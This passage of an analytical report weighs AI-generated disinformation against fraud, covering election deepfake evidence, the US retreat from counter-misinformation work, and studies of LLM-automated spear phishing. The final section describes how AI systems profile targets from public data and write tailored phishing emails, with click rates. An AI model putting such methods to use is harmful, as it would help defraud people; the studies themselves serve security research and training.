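Some writers blur these levels. Rickli and Knappe, in *How AI-era disinformation targets both human and machine cognition*, call swarms "still nascent" but say the risk is "not hypothetical", because 500 AI agents in a university simulation coordinated on their own to promote a political candidate. The simulation is good evidence that agents can organise such a campaign, but not that real voters would believe them or that a real platform would fail to notice.

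AI also hasn't removed the need for people, who still supply local knowledge, established accounts and political judgement. In their October paper, which focuses on Mali and Ethiopia, Schroeder and colleagues expect operations that combine people with AI to come before autonomous ones. Small models that run on ordinary computers can cheaply write short political messages in an assigned persona, but that doesn't show what a whole campaign would cost.

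Language is also still an obstacle for attackers, since models perform worse in many African languages than in English. But this offers limited protection. The shortage of data that weakens the models also weakens automated moderation and fact-checking in those languages, and an attacker can hire a local speaker or switch to French.

### Whether the damage is comparable

Mazurczyk and colleagues call disinformation one of the most potent cybersecurity threats to businesses, governments and society. Their evidence is thin. They cite a 2019 poll in which 57% of internet users worldwide were concerned about false information, the highest figure for any online risk, but this measured worry rather than harm. They also concede that disinformation does not have to earn its makers anything directly, though some have used it to move share prices or have earned income by spreading it.

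Caramancion and colleagues compare disinformation with phishing and other attacks, category by category. Under harm to users, they list identity theft, lost money and heavy fines for phishing, and psychological effects and social conflict for disinformation. The comparison shows that disinformation does several kinds of harm. They don't quantify the harm, so the comparison can't show that it is as great as the harm from the other attacks.

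It also matters who suffers the loss, because nobody has the job of preventing it when the victim is the public. The machinery maker lost its own money, and preventing that was somebody's job.

Supporters of the cyber view can reply that cybersecurity already covers harm to outsiders. When ransomware shuts down a hospital, the patients suffer although they own none of its computers. This reply is fair about harm but less so about responsibility, because the hospital must restore its systems, while no one has a matching duty to restore people's confidence in the electricity supply. However, the accounts and recommendation systems that spread a rumour belong to companies, and a government can require those companies to act.

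Lin (2021), a cyber policy researcher at Stanford University, told a congressional subcommittee that information warfare aims to influence the beliefs or behaviour of an audience, which may be one person or a whole nation. He called its online form an existential threat to American society and democracy (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Congressional testimony*, 2021). However, he doubts that the usual cybersecurity methods suit it.

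### Defences that carry over

"There's no downloadable patch for the human mind," Lin told Inside Cybersecurity, a trade publication. Once a software maker fixes a flaw, every customer can install the fix, but a viewer who learns that one video was fake may still believe the next. Lin (2020) had also pointed out that cybersecurity budgets mostly pay for computer science and engineering, with much less going to the psychology of influence.

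Like misinformation, many ordinary security problems can't be patched. Phishing also works by giving someone a false belief, and firms deal with it through training, filters and rules about calling back to verify requests. Nimmo says he and Hutchins designed their kill chain for any operation with "a human at both ends of the chain".

Mazurczyk and colleagues take spam as their precedent. Defenders never eliminated it, but decades of work kept most of it out of people's inboxes. The researchers propose four layers of defence against disinformation: the social network, the internet provider, the user's device and the user. In the minister's case, the platform might mark the video as doubtful, and the viewer's browser might check it against trusted outlets and warn the viewer before they shared it. If the browser detected the forgery first, it could alert the platform. The layers should use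 different methods, so that one may catch a forgery that another misses.

Spam is an easier problem, though, because hardly anyone wants it. A spam filter acts on the recipient's behalf, whereas many people seek out political falsehoods and share them. The proposal that internet providers block disinformation sites, as they do phishing sites, raises a similar difficulty. A bank can confirm that a phishing page is not its own, and a newspaper can do the same for a copy of its website. But if a genuine news site publishes one false story among twenty true ones, somebody has to judge that story and decide whether to block the true ones too.

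Schroeder and colleagues try to avoid that judgement by focusing on behaviour. Their *Science* article recommends that platforms continuously look for patterns of coordination that independent users would be unlikely to produce, and let outsiders audit the results. Users could choose to hide posts that probably came from a swarm, and researchers could test the detectors against simulated swarms. Like much of cybersecurity, these measures aim to make manipulation more expensive and easier to discover.

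This approach also has drawbacks. Real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar messages, and attackers could train a swarm to imitate them. Stronger identity checks would make fake accounts harder to create but could endanger dissidents who need to stay anonymous.

Sharing incident data is the least controversial borrowing. ENISA called for structured reporting between the cybersecurity and disinformation communities in 2022.

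Six of the eight experts whom García-Alcaraz and colleagues interviewed thought that better cybersecurity would help against disinformation. Five thought that work against disinformation would also help cybersecurity, one of them because it helps protect people from scams and data theft. The two security specialists, who had described the link as structural, expected it to do nothing for cybersecurity. Their view is hard to reconcile with treating the two as a single problem.

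## The case that its effects are overstated

The claim that AI makes misinformation more dangerous by removing the old limits of skill, language and labour holds only if those limits mattered. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) doubt that they did, arguing in *Misinformation reloaded* that people could already spread lies for almost nothing and that most of the public wasn't paying attention. After the 2024 elections, Simon and Altay (2025) concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that the predicted wave of AI manipulation had not arrived.

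### Supply, demand and attention

Simon, Altay and Mercier argue that a larger supply of misinformation increases consumption only if misinformation was scarce or some people couldn't find what they wanted, and they see no sign of either. False stories are plentiful and free, yet the average internet user reads few of them. A small group of very active users accounts for most of the reading. These users tend to distrust institutions or have strong party loyalties, and they go looking for such stories.

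In the example of the energy minister, people who already believe that the government is hiding the state of the grid had plenty of material to support that belief before the video with the cloned voice appeared. People who get their news from a public broadcaster will probably never see the video. Attention is limited, so a thousand extra fakes compete for it mainly with existing fakes.

AI can also make reliable news more appealing, for instance by helping journalists. Suppose someone reads 100 reliable stories for every false one. If AI makes reliable stories 1% more appealing, that person reads one more of them. False stories would have to become 100% more appealing for the person to read one more of those. If the person reads five false stories for every 100 reliable ones, false stories would have to become 20% more appealing. Simon, Altay and Mercier therefore estimate that AI would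 have to help misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it helps reliable news to offset the gain for reliable news.

This ratio is an average that weights every reader and story equally. A riot needs only a few hundred people, who may well come from the small group that reads a lot of misinformation. The demand argument is also weaker in data voids, topics on which little reliable information exists yet. If the minister's video appeared during a real power failure, before the grid operator made a statement, people who normally ignore rumours would be looking for news. Simon and Altay accept that AI content could have more influence in such conditions, though they see no reason for it to do better than other fakes.

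### Quality and trusted sources

Simon and Altay also think that better fakes add little, because crude ones already work on people who want to believe them. Photoshop has made convincing forgeries possible for decades, yet many people who spread falsehoods still miscaption old photographs instead. Schneier, in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adds that people share political material as a social signal. Someone who forwards a fake video of a minister to show contempt for the minister doesn't need a perfect voice clone.

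Simon and Altay argue that a video's source matters more than its visual quality. A poor phone video shared by the BBC will have more impact than a polished one from a stranger, because viewers trust the BBC to have checked it. They argue that AI can hardly make a source more trustworthy.

Two episodes from October 2026 challenge that last claim. OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, quotes the influence researcher Darren Linvill as saying that legitimate outlets were publishing the material. In Texas, a video that was probably AI-generated falsely accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct, and Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims.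 Jessica Brandt argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* (2026) that chatbots can give a falsehood more credibility than any social media post can. Neither episode shows how many readers believed the stories, but in both, falsehoods appeared in sources that people already trusted, either newspapers or chatbots.

Chatbots also reach more people than before. In 2025, Simon and Altay cited a survey in which 7% of people used generative AI for news. A Pew survey cited in States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found that about half of US adults used chatbots by June 2026, up from a third in 2024. About four in ten used them to search for information, a broader activity than following the news.

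### The 78 election deepfakes

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan examined every case of AI use in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters.

For each of the other 39 cases, they estimated the cost of making something similar without AI, for instance by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. No estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Four of these 39 deceptive cases were financial scams, which leaves 35 deceptive cases among the 74 political ones.

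Kapoor and Narayanan also found that "cheap fakes", which rely on ordinary editing or mislabelled footage, were far more common than deepfakes. In India, someone reversed the meaning of a speech by the opposition politician Rahul Gandhi by cutting out the word "not". Simon and Altay collected other counts from 2024 that show how small a share AI had:

| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers counted | Share involving AI |
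|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation examples | About 6% |
| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked election misinformation | Under 1% |
| Logically Facts, a fact-checking organisation | 1,695 fact checks | 1.35% |

These figures are dated because they describe what people did with much weaker models. They also cover only content that someone could collect and recognise as AI-made, which leaves out most phone calls. *Democracy vs Deepfakes* (DiResta, 2026) mentions reports of more than 50 million AI-generated voice calls in two months of India's 2024 campaign. A sample of viral messages would miss nearly all of these calls, though some AI use in that campaign was legitimate outreach.

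The cost comparison also depends on volume. The best-known deepfake of 2024 was a robocall that used a clone of Joe Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician who made the audio said it cost $1 and took 20 minutes, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. If an impersonator charged $300 per recording, one recording would be cheap either way, but a thousand different recordings would cost $300,000 without AI and $1,000 with it. Kapoor and Narayanan consider distribution the main bottleneck, so they could answer that somebody would still have to deliver the thousand recordings.

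*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for the shortage of deceptive deepfakes. Influencers, political consultants and other creators made their use of AI obvious or flattering to reduce their legal and reputational risks. If so, those risks explain part of the restraint, and they would deter a foreign intelligence service less.

A newer British sample gives the sceptics partial support. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) assessed 112 AI-related claims that the charity Full Fact had checked between January 2025 and March 2026. They judged that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harm, most often because too few people believed them (24 cases) or the subject was trivial (19). They judged that the other 46 had substantive potential for harm. These are judgements about what could happen, and Full Fact was unequivocal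 about AI's role in only 33 of the 112 cases. Fact-checkers also tend to pick claims that seem important, so the share of harmless claims is probably higher among all AI falsehoods than in this sample.

### Personalisation and conversation

Simon and Altay list several obstacles to using AI to write messages for each individual voter, which many people expected to be its main advantage. A campaign needs accurate, current data about each voter and still has to pay to reach them, and people dislike messages that are too closely tailored. In experiments they cite, messages that GPT-4 tailored to individuals persuaded people no better than generic ones. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, reports a later study in which neither customised messages nor long conversations with a bot did better than a single basic argument.

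Other evidence suggests that conversation does make a difference. In 2023, Simon, Altay and Mercier left out chatbots that befriend people and then mislead them, because the idea was still "entirely speculative". By November 2026, US campaigns were using chatbots to talk to voters (Bayar, 2026, *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*). According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, a study in *Nature* found that chatbots shifted people towards a candidate more effectively than video or television advertisements.

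In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon accepts that chatbots can persuade but expects them to have little effect on elections. The article discusses a study by the UK's AI Security Institute in which chatbots persuaded people mostly by supplying a lot of information, and personalisation added only a little. The researchers paid participants, and it is unclear whether anyone would talk to a political chatbot for as long at home.

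The sceptics' point about personalisation has therefore held up fairly well, but one of their other reasons for reassurance has not. In 2025 Simon and Altay suggested that AI models might persuade best when the evidence supported their claims, but Simon now acknowledges that some of the most persuasive models in the institute's study were among the least accurate.

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, also think that fears about AI-generated misinformation will probably prove exaggerated, because most people will still read little political news. They expect AI to matter most because it lets groups with few resources produce and monitor more content, and because governments that control AI development may build their own narratives into the models.

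### Small effects and damaged trust

Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters in large numbers in 2024, it would have left traces, such as discrepancies in the polls. They conclude that the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtle ones.

A small shift in votes can decide a close election, but even a small shift is hard to produce. Suppose five million people vote and the winner leads by 10,000. If 5,001 of the winner's supporters had switched sides, about one voter in a thousand, the other candidate would have won, and no opinion poll could detect so small a shift. An operation that reached 5% of voters would have to change the votes of one in fifty of them, and choose a close contest in advance. In an experiment that Simon and Altay cite, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

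Average effects also poorly predict what happens when a falsehood reaches one powerful person. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts. One commented that the extra harm from misinformation "has a ceiling". Another feared that a single viral post about a country's trade balance could lead to tariffs worth trillions. That figure is a guess, but an official who acts on a false post can do damage even if nobody else believes it.

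Surveys of belief can miss damage to trust. A viewer who recognizes the video of the minister as fake may also reject the minister's next genuine warning, but a survey that covers only the video will count that viewer as unharmed. Simon and Altay cite a small German experiment in which people who saw deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after learning that the content was fake.

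Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has changed political misinformation much, but they count the "liar's dividend" among AI's real dangers. This is the advantage politicians gain when they can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-made. Simon and Altay reply that politicians made such denials before AI, and that whether they work depends mostly on whether the audience already trusts the politician. They add that alarming claims about AI may themselves reduce trust in elections. In the later article, Simon worries more about careless use of AI by governments and newsrooms than about attempts to swing votes.

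### The argument for putting fraud first

Most of the reasons for calm about misinformation's effect on voters don't apply to the machinery maker's clerk. Demand for false stories was irrelevant because the clerk wasn't looking for any, and a phone call doesn't have to compete with other posts for attention. The quality of the fake also matters, because the clerk may know the director's voice. Kapoor and Narayanan set aside the four scams in their sample partly because, they noted, more sophisticated videos could make scams more convincing. Simon, Altay and Mercier had already warned that alarm about public opinion could overshadow scams and identity theft.

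If these effects are overstated, planners who rank mass persuasion as the top threat are arguably misplacing their effort. Money spent on countering propaganda is not available for call-back rules, payment limits or account security, which are meant to reduce fraud and account theft. A company can count its losses from those crimes and check whether a defence reduced them.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan argue for defences where misuse does its damage, such as better email filtering. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, similarly wants governments to help election officials strengthen their cyber defences instead of adding limits on AI-generated speech. Account security can also disrupt influence campaigns. Whoever posted the minister's video, for example, had to steal the radio station's account first.

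The harm that is easiest to measure may not be the largest. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 39 of the possible outcomes in their sample could affect a large part of society or all of it, while only eight could affect individuals at large, such as victims of scams or false health advice. But Full Fact checks public claims and would never record a private call to a clerk, so we can't use these numbers to rank fraud against persuasion either.

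Putting fraud first makes the most sense for a company, which bears the losses from fraud and can do little about public opinion. It makes less sense for a national government, which is responsible for elections as well as policing fraud.

### What would change minds

Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not be meaningfully better at persuasion than people working with AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, treats this as an empirical claim that evidence could refute.

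A field experiment during an election would be the best test of the wider sceptical case. A campaign could offer its chatbot to a random half of voters, without paying anyone to use it, and compare the two groups some weeks later. Sceptics should change their minds if the difference in votes or turnout were clearly larger than the same money would produce through advertising. They should also reconsider the demand argument if platform data showed that ordinary users, not only committed partisans, were seeing much more false content than before.

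Evidence that few voters talked to the chatbot, or that its effect soon faded, would weaken the case that mass persuasion is a serious threat. Another uneventful election would be weaker evidence, unless independent researchers could see what had circulated and measure trust as well as belief. Simon and Altay warn that such researchers are losing access to platform data. After the 2026 US midterms, Bode and Groome's *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026) still listed the technology's effectiveness among the open questions.

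The argument for putting fraud first depends on different evidence. It would be much weaker if AI turned out not to increase the number of frauds or their success rate, or if researchers traced a costly public event, such as a bank run, to synthetic media.

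## The case against giving the task to security agencies

People can consider AI-generated misinformation a serious threat and still not want a cybersecurity or intelligence agency to decide what is false. Part of the objection concerns free speech. US law protects most false statements, so the government usually can't ban them. But if an official asks a platform to remove a post, the platform may do so, and the post's author may never find out who asked.

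Security agencies could also be used for partisan ends, because they answer to politicians who have an interest in what counts as false. In its page on *Murthy v. Missouri*, the lawsuit described below, the American free-speech group FIRE accuses both parties of pressuring platforms in this way.

Critics also fear mission creep. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects critical infrastructure, including election systems, from attack. By early 2025 it had staff working on what CyberScoop (2025) calls "mis-, dis- and malinformation". Malinformation is genuine information used to mislead or harm, so the agency's work had expanded from protecting computer systems to addressing false statements and some true ones.

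The last objection is that countering misinformation could reduce trust in a security agency's other warnings. A hospital needs to act quickly when an agency warns of a flaw in its software, and it may hesitate if its managers think the agency is partisan. This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect and comes from the United States, where security agencies worked against election falsehoods for several years and then largely stopped.

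### CISA's work and Murthy v. Missouri

Donald Trump established CISA in his first term. According to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the agency ran a war room for every federal election from 2018 to 2024 to exchange information with state and local officials. It also taught the public about foreign disinformation. In 2020 it published a "Rumor Control" website, which ProPublica says played an important part in rebutting claims that hackers had stolen that year's election.

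Until mid-2022, CISA also forwarded other people's reports of election misinformation to the platforms, a practice known as "switchboarding". According to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), these messages typically carried a disclaimer that CISA would neither reward nor punish a company for its decision. The FBI met with platforms too, and shortly before the 2020 election it warned them that Russia might hack and leak documents. Some companies then banned hacked material. Several platforms later suppressed a report about a laptop that did belong to Hunter Biden, the Democratic candidate's son, because they mistakenly believed the report came from a Russian operation.

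Missouri and Louisiana sued the federal government on 5 May 2022, and five social media users later joined them. In July 2023 a district court ordered officials to stop urging platforms to remove protected speech. An appeals court narrowed the order but found that White House officials and the FBI had probably coerced platforms, and that CISA had "significantly encouraged" them without coercion.

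On 26 June 2024 the Supreme Court threw out the order by six votes to three. It decided only that the plaintiffs had not shown standing, the personal stake needed to sue. They had to show that a particular agency had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform suppressed their posts on it, and that there was a substantial risk of this happening again.

The evidence rarely tied a platform's restrictions on a plaintiff's posts to earlier government pressure. Jim Hoft, who runs a news website, blamed the FBI for Twitter's policy on hacked material, but Twitter had restricted his post under a different rule, on intimate images shared without consent. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the strongest case, but Facebook had started restricting her posts before almost all of its relevant contacts with the White House and the public health agency, and those contacts had largely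 died down by the time she sued.

In *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court did not decide whether CISA or the rest of the government had violated the First Amendment. The majority found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate and often used their own judgement, though officials had played a part in at least some decisions. In a dissent that two other justices joined, Alito (2024) described a censorship campaign by high-ranking officials against people with unpopular views on COVID-19. That is a more serious accusation than any based on CISA's forwarded reports alone.

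### The withdrawal

In December 2024, before the new administration acted, Congress ended the Global Engagement Center, the State Department's office for countering foreign propaganda, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Huizenga Delivers Opening Statement* (2025). The department then moved the center's staff into an office with a new name.

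On 5 February 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. CyberScoop (2025) reports that her memo, the Justice Department's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025), said this was to free resources for more pressing work and to "end risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

CISA put members of its misinformation team on leave the same month, along with two people who had already left the team. Its acting director ordered a review of all work on election security and misinformation, and Votebeat (2025) reports that she paused all election security work until the review was complete. She also halted funding for a centre that shared security information among election offices. On 17 April, Padilla and Morelle (2025), two Democrats in Congress, asked for the third time to see the review.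 CISA had confirmed the pause but told them little else.

The pause supports one of the sceptics' warnings. Because CISA handled both disputed speech and technical security, a political fight over speech also interrupted the security work. But officials could have stopped the misinformation work and kept the technical services running.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the renamed State Department office on 16 April. In *To Protect Free Speech, the Censorship-Industrial Complex Must Be Dismantled*, Rubio (2025) accused such bodies of nearly destroying America's tradition of free speech.

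The AI Action Plan, which followed on 23 July, instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change from its AI risk framework. NIST has acknowledged the instruction on the web page for its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), but in August 2026 it still described the revised version as "in progress".

The free-speech argument is weak here, because the framework is voluntary advice to organisations about their own AI systems. A bank isn't censoring anyone when it checks whether its chatbot invents interest rates. Supporters of the change could reply that government advice on misinformation nudges developers towards the government's idea of the truth.

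In August 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Congress had created in 2022. In a fact sheet, ODNI argued that other intelligence offices already did the same work. It also accused the centre's predecessor of coordinating with Twitter, Facebook and Google on their responses to the Hunter Biden laptop story. It suspected that the centre's relationship with platforms "may have been used to weaponize intelligence against Americans", but did not present this as a finding. ODNI expected the change to save at least $7 million a year, about 1% of the $700 million it expected to save from its whole reorganisation.

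ODNI continued some monitoring of foreign influence. The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats* reports that in 2026 the agency named two officials to coordinate work on election threats. They came from two of the offices that ODNI had said could do the centre's job.

CISA also resumed some of its election work, but late. In August 2026, it held a call with state election officials, which *State voting officials join CISA security call with election 85 days away* (Landers and Adams) describes as one of its first broad outreach efforts for the midterms. The day before the November vote, the New York Times still expected the agency to be largely absent. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the proposed 2027 budget would cut another $700 million from CISA, which could lead to 900 more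 layoffs.

### What each side says changed

Defenders of the withdrawal point first to a settlement of the *Murthy* litigation in March 2026. The Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* reproduces its main terms, which bar CISA, the Surgeon General and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) from threatening social media companies with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The agencies also may not direct or veto the companies' moderation decisions. Louisiana can enforce these terms in court, a protection that critics of government pressure did not win in 2024.

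The settlement is narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Particle News' *Federal consent decree bars three agencies from coercing major platforms* reports that it lasts ten years and protects only the plaintiffs' accounts and official posts from the two states. It does not bind the White House or the FBI, the two bodies the appeals court had most clearly accused of coercion. A headline in *Schmitt Celebrates Historic First Amendment Victory in Landmark Missouri V. Biden Case* (2026), from Senator Eric Schmitt's office, claims the settlement "concludes" that the government censored Americans, but the government admitted no wrongdoing.

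Officials are still allowed to give companies information to use as they wish and to say publicly that a post is wrong, according to MTSU's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree* (2026). Under those terms, CISA could probably resume forwarding reports with its old disclaimer, so its withdrawal from this work was mostly a political choice and not a court requirement.

After settling a related case in May 2026, the Justice Department (2026) called more speech "the proper antidote" to speech one doesn't like. That is a good reason not to remove posts, but a poor reason to end public corrections, because Rumor Control and the 2024 briefings at which intelligence officials warned about deepfakes of Kamala Harris were also more speech.

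Critics of the withdrawal emphasise lost staff and broken connections. *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026), from the Brennan Center, a voting-rights organisation, reports that CISA lost about a third of its workforce, including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation. ODNI had lost more than 500 people, roughly 30% of its staff, by August 2025. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked how a warning would now reach local election officials even if intelligence agencies found something. State officials from Michigan and Georgia described strained relationships at a hearing hosted by Democrats, according to Nextgov's *Federal drawdown of election support ‘destroyed’ ongoing relationships, experts say* (2026).

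These accounts are good evidence that the government lost capacity, but they don't show that any foreign operation succeeded as a result. If most such operations persuade few people, as the sceptics in the previous section argue, the loss matters less for public opinion than for practical problems such as a hoax about a polling place. Companies can also find operations, as OpenAI did with the Iranian one in October 2026. But they do so by choice, and the Brennan Center thinks the government has an advantage in detecting these operations.

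The withdrawal has not kept agencies out of partisan disputes. Raw Story's *Officials fear cybersecurity agency meant to protect US elections compromised by Trump* (2026), an excerpt from a ProPublica investigation, reports that in 2025 political appointees at the Department of Homeland Security asked CISA to secretly acquire a voting machine and hack it. The Brennan Center's *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026) accuses ODNI of chasing debunked theories about past elections. *Voting officials fear DHS may actually be a threat to elections* (Parks, 2026) reports that by June 2026 some voting officials feared that the department, CISA's parent, might itself threaten elections.

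These fears, which come largely from officials who opposed the cuts, strengthen the argument from partisan use, because an administration those officials distrust would now control an agency with the authority to label falsehoods. The fears also complicate the argument about trust. They arose after CISA had given up most of its misinformation work, so leaving that work was not enough to make the agency look neutral.

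### Judging behaviour instead of truth

The EU's concept of FIMI offers officials a way to act without deciding whether a post is accurate, because it concerns behaviour and not content. One example is what the EEAS calls coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which organised groups use multiple fake accounts to mislead audiences. The EEAS's 2026 strategy focuses on the companies, intermediaries and money behind such operations, and uses sanctions, police work and platform regulation to make them more expensive.

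The test still involves judgement. The EEAS counts only behaviour that could harm "values, procedures and political processes", and a government could easily find that its critics harm its values. European governments also restrict speakers by identity. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that France's media regulator ordered Meta, Telegram and X to stop showing French users the accounts of EU-sanctioned Russian outlets and individuals. Such an order would block true reports from those accounts as well as false ones.

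The European vocabulary did not satisfy American critics either. The State Department office that Rubio closed was called Counter Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference, and he dismissed the name as a disguise for the old centre. A better definition is unlikely to change the minds of people who distrust an agency.

The European test works well when fake accounts spread a true story. Suppose the energy minister really had planned power cuts and kept them secret. A newspaper reveals the plan, and sixty fake accounts run from abroad promote the article. An agency that looked only for falsehoods would find nothing to act on. An agency applying the European test could ask platforms to remove the accounts and leave the article alone. It would have to explain that it had not judged the story, or the minister could dismiss an accurate report as foreign propaganda.

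The laptop case shows how this can go wrong. The platforms suppressed that report because they misjudged where it came from, so a rule against judging truth would not have prevented the error. A rule that agencies and platforms act only when they have evidence that an account is fake might have prevented it, because the New York Post had published the story openly.

The European approach is harder to apply to a false story that a citizen spreads openly. A retired nurse might see the faked video of the minister and tell her 3,000 followers, under her own name, that the power will go off on Sunday. Her post would fall outside the test because she hid nothing and coordinated with nobody, and this would be true even if she had invented the story herself. If a foreign government had paid her to post it, she could count as a proxy, but an agency would have to investigate her to find out, and a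 mistaken post is a poor reason to investigate a citizen.

Someone who sincerely shares a false video of a minister announcing power cuts can still harm people who rush out to buy generators. But a security agency doesn't have to correct the claim. The grid operator knows whether it plans any cuts and the minister knows whether the video is real, so either can respond. An election office can likewise publish the correct voting date without asking a platform to remove anything, but it needs to hear about the false date in time and have someone available to respond. *Renewed CISA support comes too late for midterm prep* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports officials' warnings that the cuts at CISA had left smaller jurisdictions with fewer resources.

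## Whether synthetic text, voices and video deceive chosen targets

Experiments provide good evidence that generative AI can write fraudulent emails that people click on, for a few cents each. The evidence is less clear on whether AI deceives people better than a skilled human does. These experiments can't measure what victims lose, because researchers aren't allowed to steal from participants.

Most of these experiments concern spear phishing, in which a criminal uses facts about one person or a small group to write them a fraudulent message. An example is an email to the machinery maker's clerk that mentions last week's delivery from a real supplier. Ordinary phishing uses a generic message, such as a notice to the whole company that "your mailbox is full."

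### The 54% result

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people in and around universities, offering each a $5 gift card or donation. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and did not know the study was about phishing. The researchers split them at random into four groups and recorded who clicked the link in the email.

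| Who wrote the email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Control (adapted spam) | 12% |
| Human experts | 54% |
| AI, fully automated | 54% |
| AI, with human corrections | 56% |

The control email began as spam from the researchers' own inboxes, which the researchers toned down until mail programs stopped blocking it. Everyone in the group received the same final version, which mentioned a research seminar. The 12% figure represents about three people out of 26, but it is not unusual for ordinary phishing. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) reports a click rate of 12.47% for 192,840 simulated phishing emails sent to 19,341 faculty, staff and other employees between 2016 and 2020.

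The human experts wrote a single invitation to join some research projects, broad enough to suit everyone in their group. The AI system looked up each person online and wrote about that person's own work. Tailored AI emails scored the same as one good human template, so the result doesn't show that AI matches an expert who researches each target. With about 25 people in a group, the margin of error is also close to 20 percentage points either way, which could hide a large difference.

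A year earlier, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) had found that human methods worked much better than GPT-4. In that trial of 112 people, GPT-4's emails got 30–44% of recipients to click, while emails written with an expert method got 69–79%. Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI had since caught up. But the human emails also did worse in the later study, so the participants or the emails probably differed between the two. The journal version of the later study, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), has the same click rates, so its results describe models from 2024.

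A click is also some way from a loss. The victim still has to enter a password or approve a payment, and the criminal has to collect the money before somebody stops it. Heiding and colleagues did not measure any of this. For their cost estimates they borrowed a figure from marketing, where the median share of visits that lead to a sale is 2.35%. On that assumption:

1,000 emails × 54% who click × 2.35% who pay = about 13 paying victims

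The lowest assumed rate, 0.6%, gives three victims, and the highest, 7.9%, gives 43. The highest rate is 13 times the lowest, while the AI emails got about 4.5 times as many clicks as the control. The number of victims could therefore depend more on what happens after the click than on who wrote the email.

### Trials on working staff

The largest test of personalised AI phishing, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), covered 7,741 employees of TU Braunschweig, a German university. It was part of the university's security training. The researchers' software searched the web for each employee's email address and found public information on 4,010 people. Most of these people got a personalised email written by AI, and 100 got one written by a senior researcher, who spent seven minutes on each. The remaining employees,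 including 600 of the 4,010, got a generic email written by either a person or an AI model.

The paper's headline is that AI personalisation "almost triples" the click rate, from 3.9% to 10.0%. That comparison is slightly unfair, because most people who received generic emails had no public information online, and such people may differ in how they use email. The detailed results allow a better comparison:

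| Email and recipients | Delivered | Clicked | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a human | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, to people with public information | 547 | 32 | 5.9% |
| Generic, to people without public information | 3,106 | 112 | 3.6% |

(The rate for AI emails is 10.4% of those delivered; the paper's 10.0% is a share of those sent.)

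Among people with public information about them, personalised AI emails did about 1.8 times as well as generic ones. This difference is substantial and too large to put down to chance. The paper's multiple of 2.74 is higher partly because it matches the rate for all personalised emails, including the very successful ones written by humans. *AI Goes Phishing*, a press release from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the researchers work, gives 2.4.

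The human-written emails did more than twice as well as the AI ones, a comparison the 2024 experiment lacked. The difference is clear, even though 24 clicks out of 99 is a small sample. Czybik and colleagues used fairly small models that run on an attacker's own hardware, and when they tried ChatGPT on a few volunteers, it produced better profiles. The models available in late 2026 are much stronger again, so the human lead may well have shrunk or vanished, but showing this would require a trial of this size with current models.

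Having more information about a target did not make the AI's emails more effective. People with little or a moderate amount of public information clicked on about 12% of their personalised emails. Those with the most clicked on 6.3%, only slightly more than the 5.5% of generic emails they clicked on. Czybik and colleagues found that with long profiles the model paraphrased more and departed from the facts, which made the emails vaguer. People with long public profiles may also be warier, though they clicked on generic emails only slightly less often than other people did.

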